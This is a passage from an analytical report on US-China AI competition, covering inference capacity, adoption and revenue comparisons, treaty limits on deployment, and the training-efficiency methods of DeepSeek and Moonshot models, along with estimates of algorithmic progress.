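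Chinese and American companies may also use different shares of their chips for inference. DeepSeek puts more than 70% of its compute into training, according to 张's account of Epoch AI's research, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. If Chinese companies in general used 30% of their chips for inference and American companies used 50%, the ratio in the example would rise from 2.4 to 4.

If China releases the efficient model's weights, American companies can run it on their own chips, and the ratio goes back to 7.2. China would keep its efficiency advantage only if it withheld the model, if the gain came from something else, such as better serving software, or if American customers refused to use Chinese models, which many of them currently use.

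The formula also treats the whole chip stock as available for agents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Some of the rest is used to recommend videos and select advertisements. Companies could move those chips to agents, but they would have to give up existing business.

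The US lead is larger per person because China has more people. If the United States has 7.2 times as many agents as China in total, it has about 29 times as many per person. If it has 2.4 times as many in total, it has about ten times as many per person. The per-person ratio better indicates how much AI could raise an average worker's output, but the total matters more for a research program or a cyberattack.

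### Who uses AI

Surveys of AI use disagree about which country is ahead. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, collected three of them. The table adds a survey of manufacturers that TechNode Global reported.

| Survey | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
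| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use among those surveyed | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Reported by TechNode Global | Manufacturers using AI | 71% | 57% |

Whether the United States or China leads in AI use depends on whether the measure is the share of people who use AI or the number of users. Microsoft's figures show that working-age Americans are 1.7 times as likely to use AI as working-age Chinese people, but CSIS calculates that Microsoft's percentages imply 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States. A treaty that counted users would put China ahead by 2.6 to 1.

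The four rows give little information about how deeply people use AI. An engineer who directs agents all day counts the same as someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. SAS and Coleman Parkes found that more Chinese organizations used AI, but American ones were slightly ahead in fully implementing it. According to China Innovation Watch, McKinsey's worldwide survey for 2025 found that 88% of organizations used AI in at least one function, but only 23% were expanding their use of agents and only 6% credited AI with more than 5% of their operating profit.

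The same newsletter questions a widely circulated figure from the research firm IDC, which put the use of AI and agents among Chinese industrial companies at 47.5% in 2025, up from 9.6% in 2024. A fivefold rise in one year is hard to believe unless the definition changed, and China's main planning agency was already citing the 2025 figure in August 2025. No equivalent figure exists for American industrial companies.

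Chinese chatbots have large audiences. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Tongyi about 170 million and DeepSeek about 130 million, according to the QuestMobile data that 张 cites. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users worldwide. These counts overlap, since one person can use several services. Most users pay nothing, and only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025.

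### Revenue and open-weight models

Chris Miller considers revenue the best metric of deployment. It reflects depth of use better, and by that measure the United States is far ahead. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* puts the annualized totals at $11 billion for the Chinese firms and $105 billion for the two American ones.

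ByteDance earns about $4 billion of the Chinese total and Alibaba $2.4 billion. Zhipu AI earns $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion. A separate count by the research firm Rhodium Group, which adds the video company Kuaishou, came to $10.7 billion, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The two totals are closer than the company figures behind them. For example, Rhodium put DeepSeek at $500 million, half of Epoch AI's figure.

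Both comparisons cover only part of each country's AI business. The American figures leave out Google, Microsoft and Meta. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly count paid access to their models, so they miss much of what AI adds to the companies' shopping, video and advertising businesses.

Revenue understates Chinese use because Chinese models have lower prices. If an average task costs an eighth as much on a Chinese model, Chinese companies with a tenth of the US revenue would handle about four-fifths as many tasks. The real price difference for a comparable mix of work is unknown, so this example shows only that a tenfold gap in revenue is consistent with a small gap in use.

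Open weights hide more of a model's use, because other companies can sell access to it. Zhipu released GLM 5.3 Flash in August with its weights, and by the next day 12 other companies were selling access to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. After 20 days there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%, while total use of the model grew by 17%. 张 reports an Epoch AI estimate that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek.

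OpenRouter's traffic data is the most popular evidence for Chinese success abroad because OpenRouter publishes it. Fortune (2026) reported that all five of the most-used models there in mid-July were Chinese. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 46.4% of the marketplace's tokens in September and American models 35.7%. Anthropic had 14.8% of the tokens but more than half of the spending.

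Those shares are weak evidence of worldwide use. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models and prices, and its data leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from the company that makes a model. Tokens are also a poor unit of work, because a model that needs twice as many tokens to finish the same task is counted as being used twice as much.

Other evidence confirms that the use is real but doesn't show how much there is. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. Many of these are probably experiments that hardly anyone runs. But Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi.

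Airbnb uses a Chinese model to answer its customers, and it is unclear which country gains power as a result. An American company becomes more productive, while China gains influence over the tools that developers learn, and possibly some income. Moonshot now requires large hosting companies to negotiate a commercial agreement before they sell access to Kimi K3, and it is reportedly seeking up to 30% of the revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends more American support for open models because of this influence. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) points out that low prices are less of an advantage in consumer markets, since most people use free versions and never see the difference in price.

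### Factories, targets and armed forces

China's clearest lead is in factories. According to CSIS, it had 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation in 2024, more than five times the 393,700 in the United States. But many industrial robots repeat a fixed program and contain no AI of the kind a treaty would cover. China also has several times as many factory workers, so the difference per worker is much smaller.

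The robots may matter more for future AI power. The USCC report argues that using AI in manufacturing and robotics produces specialized data that could compound into an advantage over American developers. According to *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026), a RAND study of 1,181 AI developers found American firms concentrated in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity, and Chinese firms in robotics, autonomous driving, manufacturing, transport and energy. The study covers AI developers, though, and the markets they target are weaker evidence of use than their actual customers. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) similarly judges China dominant in connected devices and the G7 countries and their partners dominant in digital applications and services.

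The Chinese government has made wide use of AI an explicit goal. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology that benefits many industries, not human-level general intelligence. Their main program for achieving this is "AI Plus". The State Council's August 2025 plan for the program aims for AI agents and intelligent devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

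The United States has no comparable national target, and the Chinese ones are hard to interpret because "penetration" could mean the share of companies that have bought a product, of workers who use it, or of devices that contain it. In his review of Ding's book, the historian Victor Seow asked what counts as successful uptake, and by whose metrics. The same question applies to the Chinese targets, because officials who must report progress toward 90% have good reason to choose a generous definition.

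Public evidence of military use consists of individual cases, with no totals. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model for intelligence work. A contract's maximum value doesn't show how widely soldiers use a system, and a research paper doesn't show that any unit adopted the model. Both governments keep the most important uses secret, so the uses a rival would fear most are the hardest to measure.

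### What a limit on deployment could cover

A treaty can't set a limit on diffusion as a whole, since no single number represents it. The parties would have to choose something narrower, such as inference capacity, the number of agents or particular military uses.

Inference capacity is the easiest to define, and operators could calculate the total from their own records. But training now includes a lot of inference, both in reinforcement learning and in writing synthetic data. A cap that covered this work would also limit training, while exempting it would let a company relabel commercial inference as research.

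Whether to set the cap per country or per person would be contentious. If both countries had the same total cap, China would get a quarter of the American allowance per person. The United States would almost certainly refuse an equal cap per person, because it would give China four times the American total.

A cap on the number of agents would require the parties to define one agent. Ten agents that write 50 tokens a second produce as much text as five that write 100. One agent can also start others, give each part of the task and shut them down a minute later. Counting tokens or computing time instead would avoid these problems, but it would turn the limit back into a cap on inference.

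Limits on military AI can restrict how it is used instead of how much is used. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the understanding that Bessent described in November 2026 extends the principle to major military decisions. But an army that kept a person in charge of every strike could still use thousands of AI agents to analyze satellite images, plan supply routes and find faults in an enemy's software. A ban that also covered these tasks would have to distinguish them from nearly identical civilian ones.

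### Why civilian use would probably stay free

Neither government has much reason to accept a general limit on civilian use. China would have to abandon AI Plus. The White House describes AI as an industrial revolution, and American investors have paid for data centers expecting customers to use them. CSIS notes that, excluding spending on information-processing equipment and software, the American economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. A cap on use would reduce the revenue meant to justify this spending.

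A cap on inference would also burden far more people than a cap on training, which directly affects a few dozen developers. Hospitals, schools, software companies and ordinary users would have to compete for a fixed supply, even though most of what they do with AI poses little danger. The recent American calls for restraint reflect this, since they concern the pace of development and not how many people use existing models.

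Using agents to do AI research, however, directly advances the frontier, so it could produce the runaway lead that Ding's theory doesn't allow for. A limit on this use wouldn't affect a hospital's use of AI. But the same agents also write ordinary software, and a company could describe much of its AI research as routine engineering.

If an agreement limited training but not deployment, companies would move chips from training to deployment. Suppose the United States has 72 units of chips and China has 10, and each uses half for inference, so that 36 and 5 units run agents. A strict training cap might lead both to raise that share to 90%, or 64.8 and 9 units. The ratio would still be 7.2 to 1, but both countries would run 80% more agents, and the American lead would grow from 31 units to almost 56.

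The two countries would then compete to build and fill data centers. Rhodium estimates that Chinese companies will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion for data centers in the United States, according to 凤凰网. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan to minus 16 billion in a year, so they may struggle to spend much more. China would do better in areas where chips matter less, such as factory automation, cheap devices and efficient models that other countries can run themselves.

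This changes who loses from a performance ceiling. A ceiling would end the American lead of several months in model quality, but it would also create the situation in RAND's example, where both countries have equal models and the one with more chips runs more agents. Washington might accept that, but Beijing could reasonably object that its developers would match the best American models and still face several times as many copies of them.

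## How much compute have Chinese labs learned to save?

Chinese developers stay within months of the American frontier with a fraction of the chips, partly because they have learned to get more from each chip. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. The model is old, but DeepSeek published enough about it for outsiders to check the company's claims with simple arithmetic.

### What $5.6 million paid for

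V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the full training cost $5.576 million.

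These figures are consistent with each other. Dividing the pre-training FLOP by the pre-training hours gives 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. That is about 35% of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or 17% in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for most of the work. Both percentages are ordinary. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of the hours, each chip would have had to run well above its peak speed.

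The price covers only the final run. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cluster itself. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the 2,048 H800s alone would have cost about $61 million. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and 5,000 hours is surely too little to include training that model. It therefore makes little sense to compare $5.6 million with the yearly budget of an American lab, as many commentators did in January 2025.

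A fairer comparison is with another final training run. Meta reported 30.8 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released five months before V3. DeepSeek used about an eleventh as many GPU hours for V3 and got better results on most tests.

### Where the savings come from

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. In most of V3's layers, the mixture-of-experts design divides the feed-forward part into 256 small networks, called experts, and adds one more that handles every token. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and picks the eight with the highest scores, so the chips don't have to run the other 248. The layer then adds up the eight experts' outputs, weighted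 by score.

By the 6ND rule, a model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would need 18 times as much compute to train on the same text. The real saving is smaller, because such a model would also perform better. The right comparison is with an ordinary model of equal performance, which would have between 37 billion and 671 billion parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models also have drawbacks. If the router kept choosing the same few experts, the chips holding them would fall behind while the others sat idle. DeepSeek therefore slightly lowers an expert's score when the expert has too much work and slightly raises it when the expert has too little. Tokens also have to travel between chips to reach different experts. On the H800's slow links, this took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers and transferred the tokens from one batch of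 text while doing the arithmetic for another, which avoided most of the delay.

The second method saves memory when the model is running. A transformer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has read, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. A standard design with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 512 numbers, a compressed version from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, plus 64 that record the token's position. For a text of 100,000 tokens, this reduces the stored data, called the KV cache, from about 400 gigabytes to 7.

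But most developers had already moved away from the standard design. A common alternative, which shares keys and values among groups of attention heads, would need about 25 gigabytes for the same text, so DeepSeek's advantage over it was less than fourfold. A smaller cache lets one chip serve more users at a time, but it does little to reduce training compute.

The third method is to store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. In theory this doubles the speed of multiplication and halves the memory needed. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values. A program normally scales a whole set of numbers by the same factor to fit the range, so one very large number can push the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale for each group of 128 activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) and each 128-by-128 block of parameters, so an extreme value affects only the numbers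 that share its scale.

A second problem was that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when adding up the products. In a test with 4,096 terms, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums to more precise 32-bit storage after every 128 terms. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of its level with 16-bit arithmetic.

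| Method | Training FLOP | Chip hours for training | Memory for running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Much lower | Lower, but chips must exchange tokens | Higher, because every expert stays loaded |
| Compressed attention memory | Little change | Little change | Much lower for long texts |
| 8-bit arithmetic | No change | Lower | Lower |

The table compares each method with an ordinary model of about equal performance. A FLOP count would reflect the saving from mixture of experts but not the saving from 8-bit arithmetic, which lets chips perform the same number of operations in less time.

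### DeepSeek V4: better methods and a bigger model

DeepSeek released two V4 models in 2026, which makes it possible to separate the effect of better methods from that of size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the smaller model, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. Its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3's. V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3.

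DeepSeek compared both with V3.2, an updated model built on V3's pre-training. It tested all three before post-training.

| Test | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

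V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of the 24 tests in the full comparison. Better methods and data therefore let DeepSeek roughly match or beat its older model with less compute. V4-Flash and V4-Pro share most of their methods and data, so the differences between them come mainly from size. On factual recall, V4-Flash scored less than two points higher than V3.2, while V4-Pro scored another 25 points higher than V4-Flash. Storing facts apparently takes parameters, and the new methods did little to reduce the number needed.

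DeepSeek was not trying to minimise training compute, which helps explain why it saved only a quarter in 16 months. It trained V3 on 400 tokens for each active parameter and V4-Flash on about 2,500. Training a small model on so much text uses more compute than training a larger model to the same quality, but the small model then takes less compute to run. V4-Flash uses about a third as many active parameters as V3 for each token it generates.

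V4's largest savings are in inference on long texts. Some layers merge the cache entries of every four tokens into one, and a small auxiliary network then selects the most relevant merged entries. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro has 250,000 merged entries in such a layer and attends to only 1,024 of them. Other layers merge the entries of every 128 tokens and attend to all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed to preserve the detail of recent text.

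With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro uses 27% as much arithmetic per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. V4-Flash uses 10% as much arithmetic and 7% as much cache. But these are DeepSeek's figures for the most favourable case. On a short question, the cache hardly matters, and V4-Pro probably does more arithmetic than V3.2 because it has a third more active parameters. The savings matter most for agents, which build up long records of their own work.

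DeepSeek also combined the experts' arithmetic and the transfers between chips in a single program. It reports that ordinary inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it did with strong alternatives that kept the two separate. DeepSeek tested the approach on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, so at least some of its savings don't depend on American hardware.

The larger models were harder to train. V3's training never had to restart from an earlier point, but V4's had sudden jumps in error, which DeepSeek traced to extreme values in the expert layers. To fix them, DeepSeek went back to a slightly earlier point in training and temporarily used a slightly older copy of the parameters to choose experts. Training runs about 20% slower this way, so DeepSeek does it only after a jump.

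### Kimi K3: two and a half times as efficient, and three times as large

In its launch announcement for *Kimi K3*, Moonshot claims a roughly 2.5-fold improvement in "scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2, released a year earlier. The same training compute should now produce an improvement that previously took about 2.5 times as much. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that the figure combines changes to the model's design with better training methods and data. It is Moonshot's own estimate, which outsiders can't easily reproduce because they would need Moonshot's data.

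Moonshot also made the model much bigger. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, compared with 32 billion in *Kimi K2*. If Moonshot trained K3 on the same amount of text, pre-training took 3.25 times as much compute. Multiplying that by the 2.5-fold efficiency gain gives about eight times the effective compute, and the extra compute contributed slightly more than the efficiency gain. If Moonshot used more text, the extra compute contributed a larger share.

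Some of the savings come from the attention layers. In a standard transformer, every layer's cache grows with the text. According to the model card for *Kimi K3*, 69 of its 93 layers instead use a method called Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. The other 24 use a variant of DeepSeek's compressed cache, which still grows with the text, so the growing part of K3's memory is about a quarter of what it would be if all 93 layers used that cache. K3's layers also draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, whereas most models add them all up.

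K3 activates 3.7% of its parameters for each token, slightly more than K2's 3.2%, even though its router picks only 16 of 896 experts. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* contrasts Moonshot's approach with DeepSeek's continuing effort to reduce activation. K3 activates more than twice as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

K3 is therefore expensive to run. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, and Moonshot recommends systems of at least 64 linked chips. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, whereas DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1 at launch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) makes the same contrast, noting that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute for American models. Price is only a rough guide to cost, but Moonshot clearly used much of the compute it saved to build a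 larger model.

### A trend that American labs share

Dario Amodei argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3's training cost was roughly on the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, so matching American models from a year earlier should have cost three to four times less. He judged V3 to be weaker than those models by the equivalent of another factor of two in cost, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. He wrote that Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is consistent with eight times DeepSeek's $5.6 million, or about $45 million.

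Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter export controls, and Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train Sonnet. The comparison with Meta is less favourable to his case. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, five months of progress should have cut the compute needed to match Llama 3.1 by a factor of 1.8, but DeepSeek used about one-eleventh as many chip hours as Meta. However, Llama 3.1 used all its parameters for every token, and Meta may have been inefficient by the standards of other American labs. It switched to mixture of experts in its next generation of models.

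OpenAI provided better evidence in August 2025, when it published the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and reported that training it took 2.1 million H100 hours. The model was stronger than V3, which came out eight months earlier, and took somewhat fewer GPU hours to train. This shows that at least one leading American lab could also train with little compute when it chose to.

The origin of the methods supports the same conclusion. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 17 of the innovations in V3's pre-training to the papers that introduced them. Only five came from DeepSeek, and Barnett warns that this share is probably too high because developers tend to cite their own work.

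Methods also spread quickly between American and Chinese labs. One example is Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Ordinary training makes large changes to a matrix of parameters in a few directions and tiny changes in the rest. Muon makes these changes more equal in size, so the model learns more from each token. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published it with colleagues in 2024. Moonshot adapted it to large models, reported that it needed about half the compute of the usual method, and used it to train Kimi K2. DeepSeek then adopted it for V4. Chinese labs publish such methods in detail, so American labs can use them to save compute almost at once. Closed American labs publish much less about their own methods.

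### How much distillation explains

American accusations of distillation became much more specific in 2026. In February, Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

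Anthropic's numbers are large enough to matter in Moonshot's case. The length of the exchanges is not public, but if they averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, Moonshot would have collected about 7 billion tokens. That is more than the 4 billion that Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. DeepSeek would have collected 0.3 billion. A small set can still be useful if a lab chooses the questions well, but 0.3 billion tokens is very little compared with the 33 trillion used to pre-train V4-Pro.

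The Decoder sees support for Kratsios's claim in K3's strong general results and weak hacking results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that skill. Moonshot could also have produced this pattern by training K3 less on hacking. GLM-5.3, from a different Chinese lab, later came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview in one test of building working attacks, so Chinese developers evidently have ways to acquire such skills other than distilling public models.

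The timing also limits what Fable could have contributed. Anthropic made Fable 5 its flagship in June, and Moonshot released K3 in mid-July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it must have finished most or all of K3's pre-training before it could use Fable's outputs, so they could have affected only the last stages of training. Earlier Claude models could have contributed for longer.

DeepSeek answered one version of the charge in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, writing that it had not deliberately trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its pre-training data included web pages with text those models had written, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. In its launch announcement, Moonshot credits K3's progress to the model's design, training and data, and does not address distillation.

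Distillation makes a lab look more efficient than its methods are, because it adds little to a model's own training compute. But it can't explain the smaller caches or the faster arithmetic, which anyone can check in the published models and code. Both companies also distil from their own models, so the word "distillation" in a Chinese technical report does not by itself mean that the lab copied another company's model. DeepSeek, for example, trained more than ten specialist versions of V4, in fields such as mathematics and programming, and then taught one model to imitate all of them.

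### Whether hidden chips explain it

Chinese labs may also have more chips than they admit. Amodei repeated reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to the GB300, a much newer Nvidia system that the United States bars from sale to China.

Neither claim would change the training compute estimates much, because the 6ND rule doesn't involve chips. Anyone can count the parameters in a published model. A company could understate the number of tokens, but it would have little reason to, since developers usually advertise large training sets.

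The known runs also didn't need a secret stockpile of chips. If K3's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, around 3,100 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could have done it in 90 days. Even two or three times as many chips, to cover more text and reinforcement learning, would be a tiny fraction of China's stock of well over a million H100-equivalents.

Extra chips would matter more for the research before the final run. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, V3's training used only 4% of them at any one time, and the rest could have run the experiments that found the savings. The final run could then have cost as little as DeepSeek reported, even if the research behind it was expensive.

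### Measuring the gain

Analysts measure gains in algorithmic efficiency at a fixed level of performance. Let C(P, t) be the smallest amount of training compute that reaches performance P with the methods available at time t. The gain between two dates, t₁ and t₂, is

G = C(P, t₁) / C(P, t₂)

and the yearly gain is

g = G^(1/(t₂ − t₁))

with time in years. If a result that took 10^25 FLOP in one year takes 10^24 FLOP two years later, G is 10 and g is about 3.2.

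*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely cited estimate. It compares how well more than 200 models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted standard texts. The compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of nearly three each year. The estimated range for the halving time, five to 14 months, corresponds to yearly factors of roughly 5.3 to 1.8.

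In December 2025 Epoch AI used scores on many benchmarks to estimate progress of about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt frontier development, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*. He looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked the least compute that any had used so far to reach each level of performance. The median of his trends was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 60-fold. Scher called it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes, and he forecast about 20-fold for the next year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

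| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | About 3× | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | About 6× (range 1× to 50×) | 4.6 months (2 months to never) |
| Scher, median | 16× | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | 2 months |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates of the yearly gain in compute efficiency range from threefold to sixtyfold. Over two years, a threefold yearly gain reduces the required compute by a factor of 9 and a sixtyfold gain by a factor of 3,600.

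### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates use different measures of progress. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, which depends on pre-training. Benchmark scores also rise with reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, but the compute figures often leave out the compute used for teacher models and data. A lab that moves work from the final training run to these uncounted stages therefore seems to have become more efficient. Training aimed at the benchmarks also makes a lab seem more efficient.

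Scher's figures also measure catching up, which is usually easier than reaching a capability level first. The first developer to reach a level has to find out what works and often uses more compute than necessary. Later developers know the level is reachable and can copy published methods or learn from the first model's outputs. The figures therefore describe a follower's position fairly well, but they are less useful for estimating how quickly the leaders' own methods improve.

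The estimated yearly saving depends heavily on which earlier model is used for comparison. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5, from eight months earlier, with about a seventh of the compute, a gain of roughly 15-fold a year. Grok 4 also had a similar score but used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and measuring from it gives a yearly gain of nearly 150-fold. The compute figures for both American models are speculative, and V4-Pro's covers only pre-training, but most of the difference between the two rates arises because Grok 4 was less efficient than GPT-5. Alibaba's Qwen3 model nearly matched Grok 4 in the same month with a hundredth of the compute, and that gap can't be due to methods improving over time.

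Epoch AI's range is also wide because compute grew while methods improved, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to better performance. The data fit large gains from compute and small gains from methods almost as well as the reverse. Separating the two requires models of different sizes trained with the same methods, and closed developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train such models.

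Moonshot's claim for K3 is closer to what Ho and colleagues measured, because it compares the training efficiency of two models from the same lab. The claimed 2.5-fold gain in a year is slightly below their estimate, so it doesn't suggest that Moonshot's methods are improving much faster than the historical trend. This is weak evidence, though, because it is one company's figure for one pair of models.

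The lower estimates therefore seem a better guide to how fast training methods improve, and the higher ones to how little compute a follower needs to reproduce a known result. A figure near 60 is probably due partly to considerable inefficiency in the first models and some uncounted compute in the later ones.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these rates assume the gain is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and colleagues' work implies that efficiency rose by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In experiments with small models, Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations of that period one at a time to measure how much compute each saved. Together, these innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10. Others, assessed from published results,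 contributed another factor of less than 10, so the total was under 100.

They then trained models of several sizes and found that most of the missing gain came from one change, the move from LSTMs to transformers. LSTMs were the leading language models before 2017 and read a text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, while many of the other innovations they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. Their results, extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the transformer.

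The mathematics is fairly simple. Suppose the prediction error under each method falls as a power of compute, C^(−a) for the old method and C^(−b) for the new one, and the two perform equally at some small amount of compute, C₀. If the new method uses C, the old one needs more compute for the same result by a factor of

G = (C / C₀)^(b/a − 1)

If b equals a, the gain is the same at every scale (here 1, because the two methods perform equally at C₀). If b is larger, the gain grows with C. With a hypothetical ratio of b/a = 1.2 and C₀ = 10^17 FLOP, the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 at 10^19 FLOP, 6.3 at 10^21 and 40 at 10^25. A researcher with a small computer and a developer with a large cluster would therefore measure very different gains from the same method.

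The extrapolation is the weakest part of this work, because Gundlach and colleagues could not train LSTMs at the scale of a 2023 frontier model. Their finding still makes it risky to apply a rate measured on the largest models to much smaller ones. If most of the historical gain came from one invention, improvement was also much slower than the yearly average for long periods, and nobody can say when the next comparable invention will arrive.

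There is little evidence on how the savings from the Chinese methods change with the size of the training run. Halving the size of each number should save a similar proportion of time in large and small runs. Compressed caches save more as texts get longer, whatever the size of the run. Mixture of experts is harder to judge because the memory and communication it needs also change with size. Neither DeepSeek's comparison of V4 with V3.2 nor Moonshot's 2.5-fold figure shows how the gain would differ in a run a thousand times smaller.

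Researchers can nevertheless discover a method on hardware far too small to show its full value. According to Barnett's 2025 catalogue, all the experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. The largest training runs now use more than a million times as much compute.

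## Whom does a compute limit favour as algorithms improve?

A treaty can cap the number of operations a developer may use, but developers will keep learning to do more with each operation. Two countries under the same limit could therefore end up with very different models, and a limit that rules out a dangerous model today could allow it a few years later. Who gains depends on the form of the limit, how fast each country's methods improve, and how long those methods stay secret.

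### A model with two countries

Let a country's effective compute be

E = C × a

where C is the physical compute of its largest training run and a is its algorithmic efficiency. Country A's largest run takes 10^26 FLOP and country B's takes 10^25. These numbers are invented for illustration, although the ratio is not far from the 14 to 1 between the largest known American and Chinese runs.

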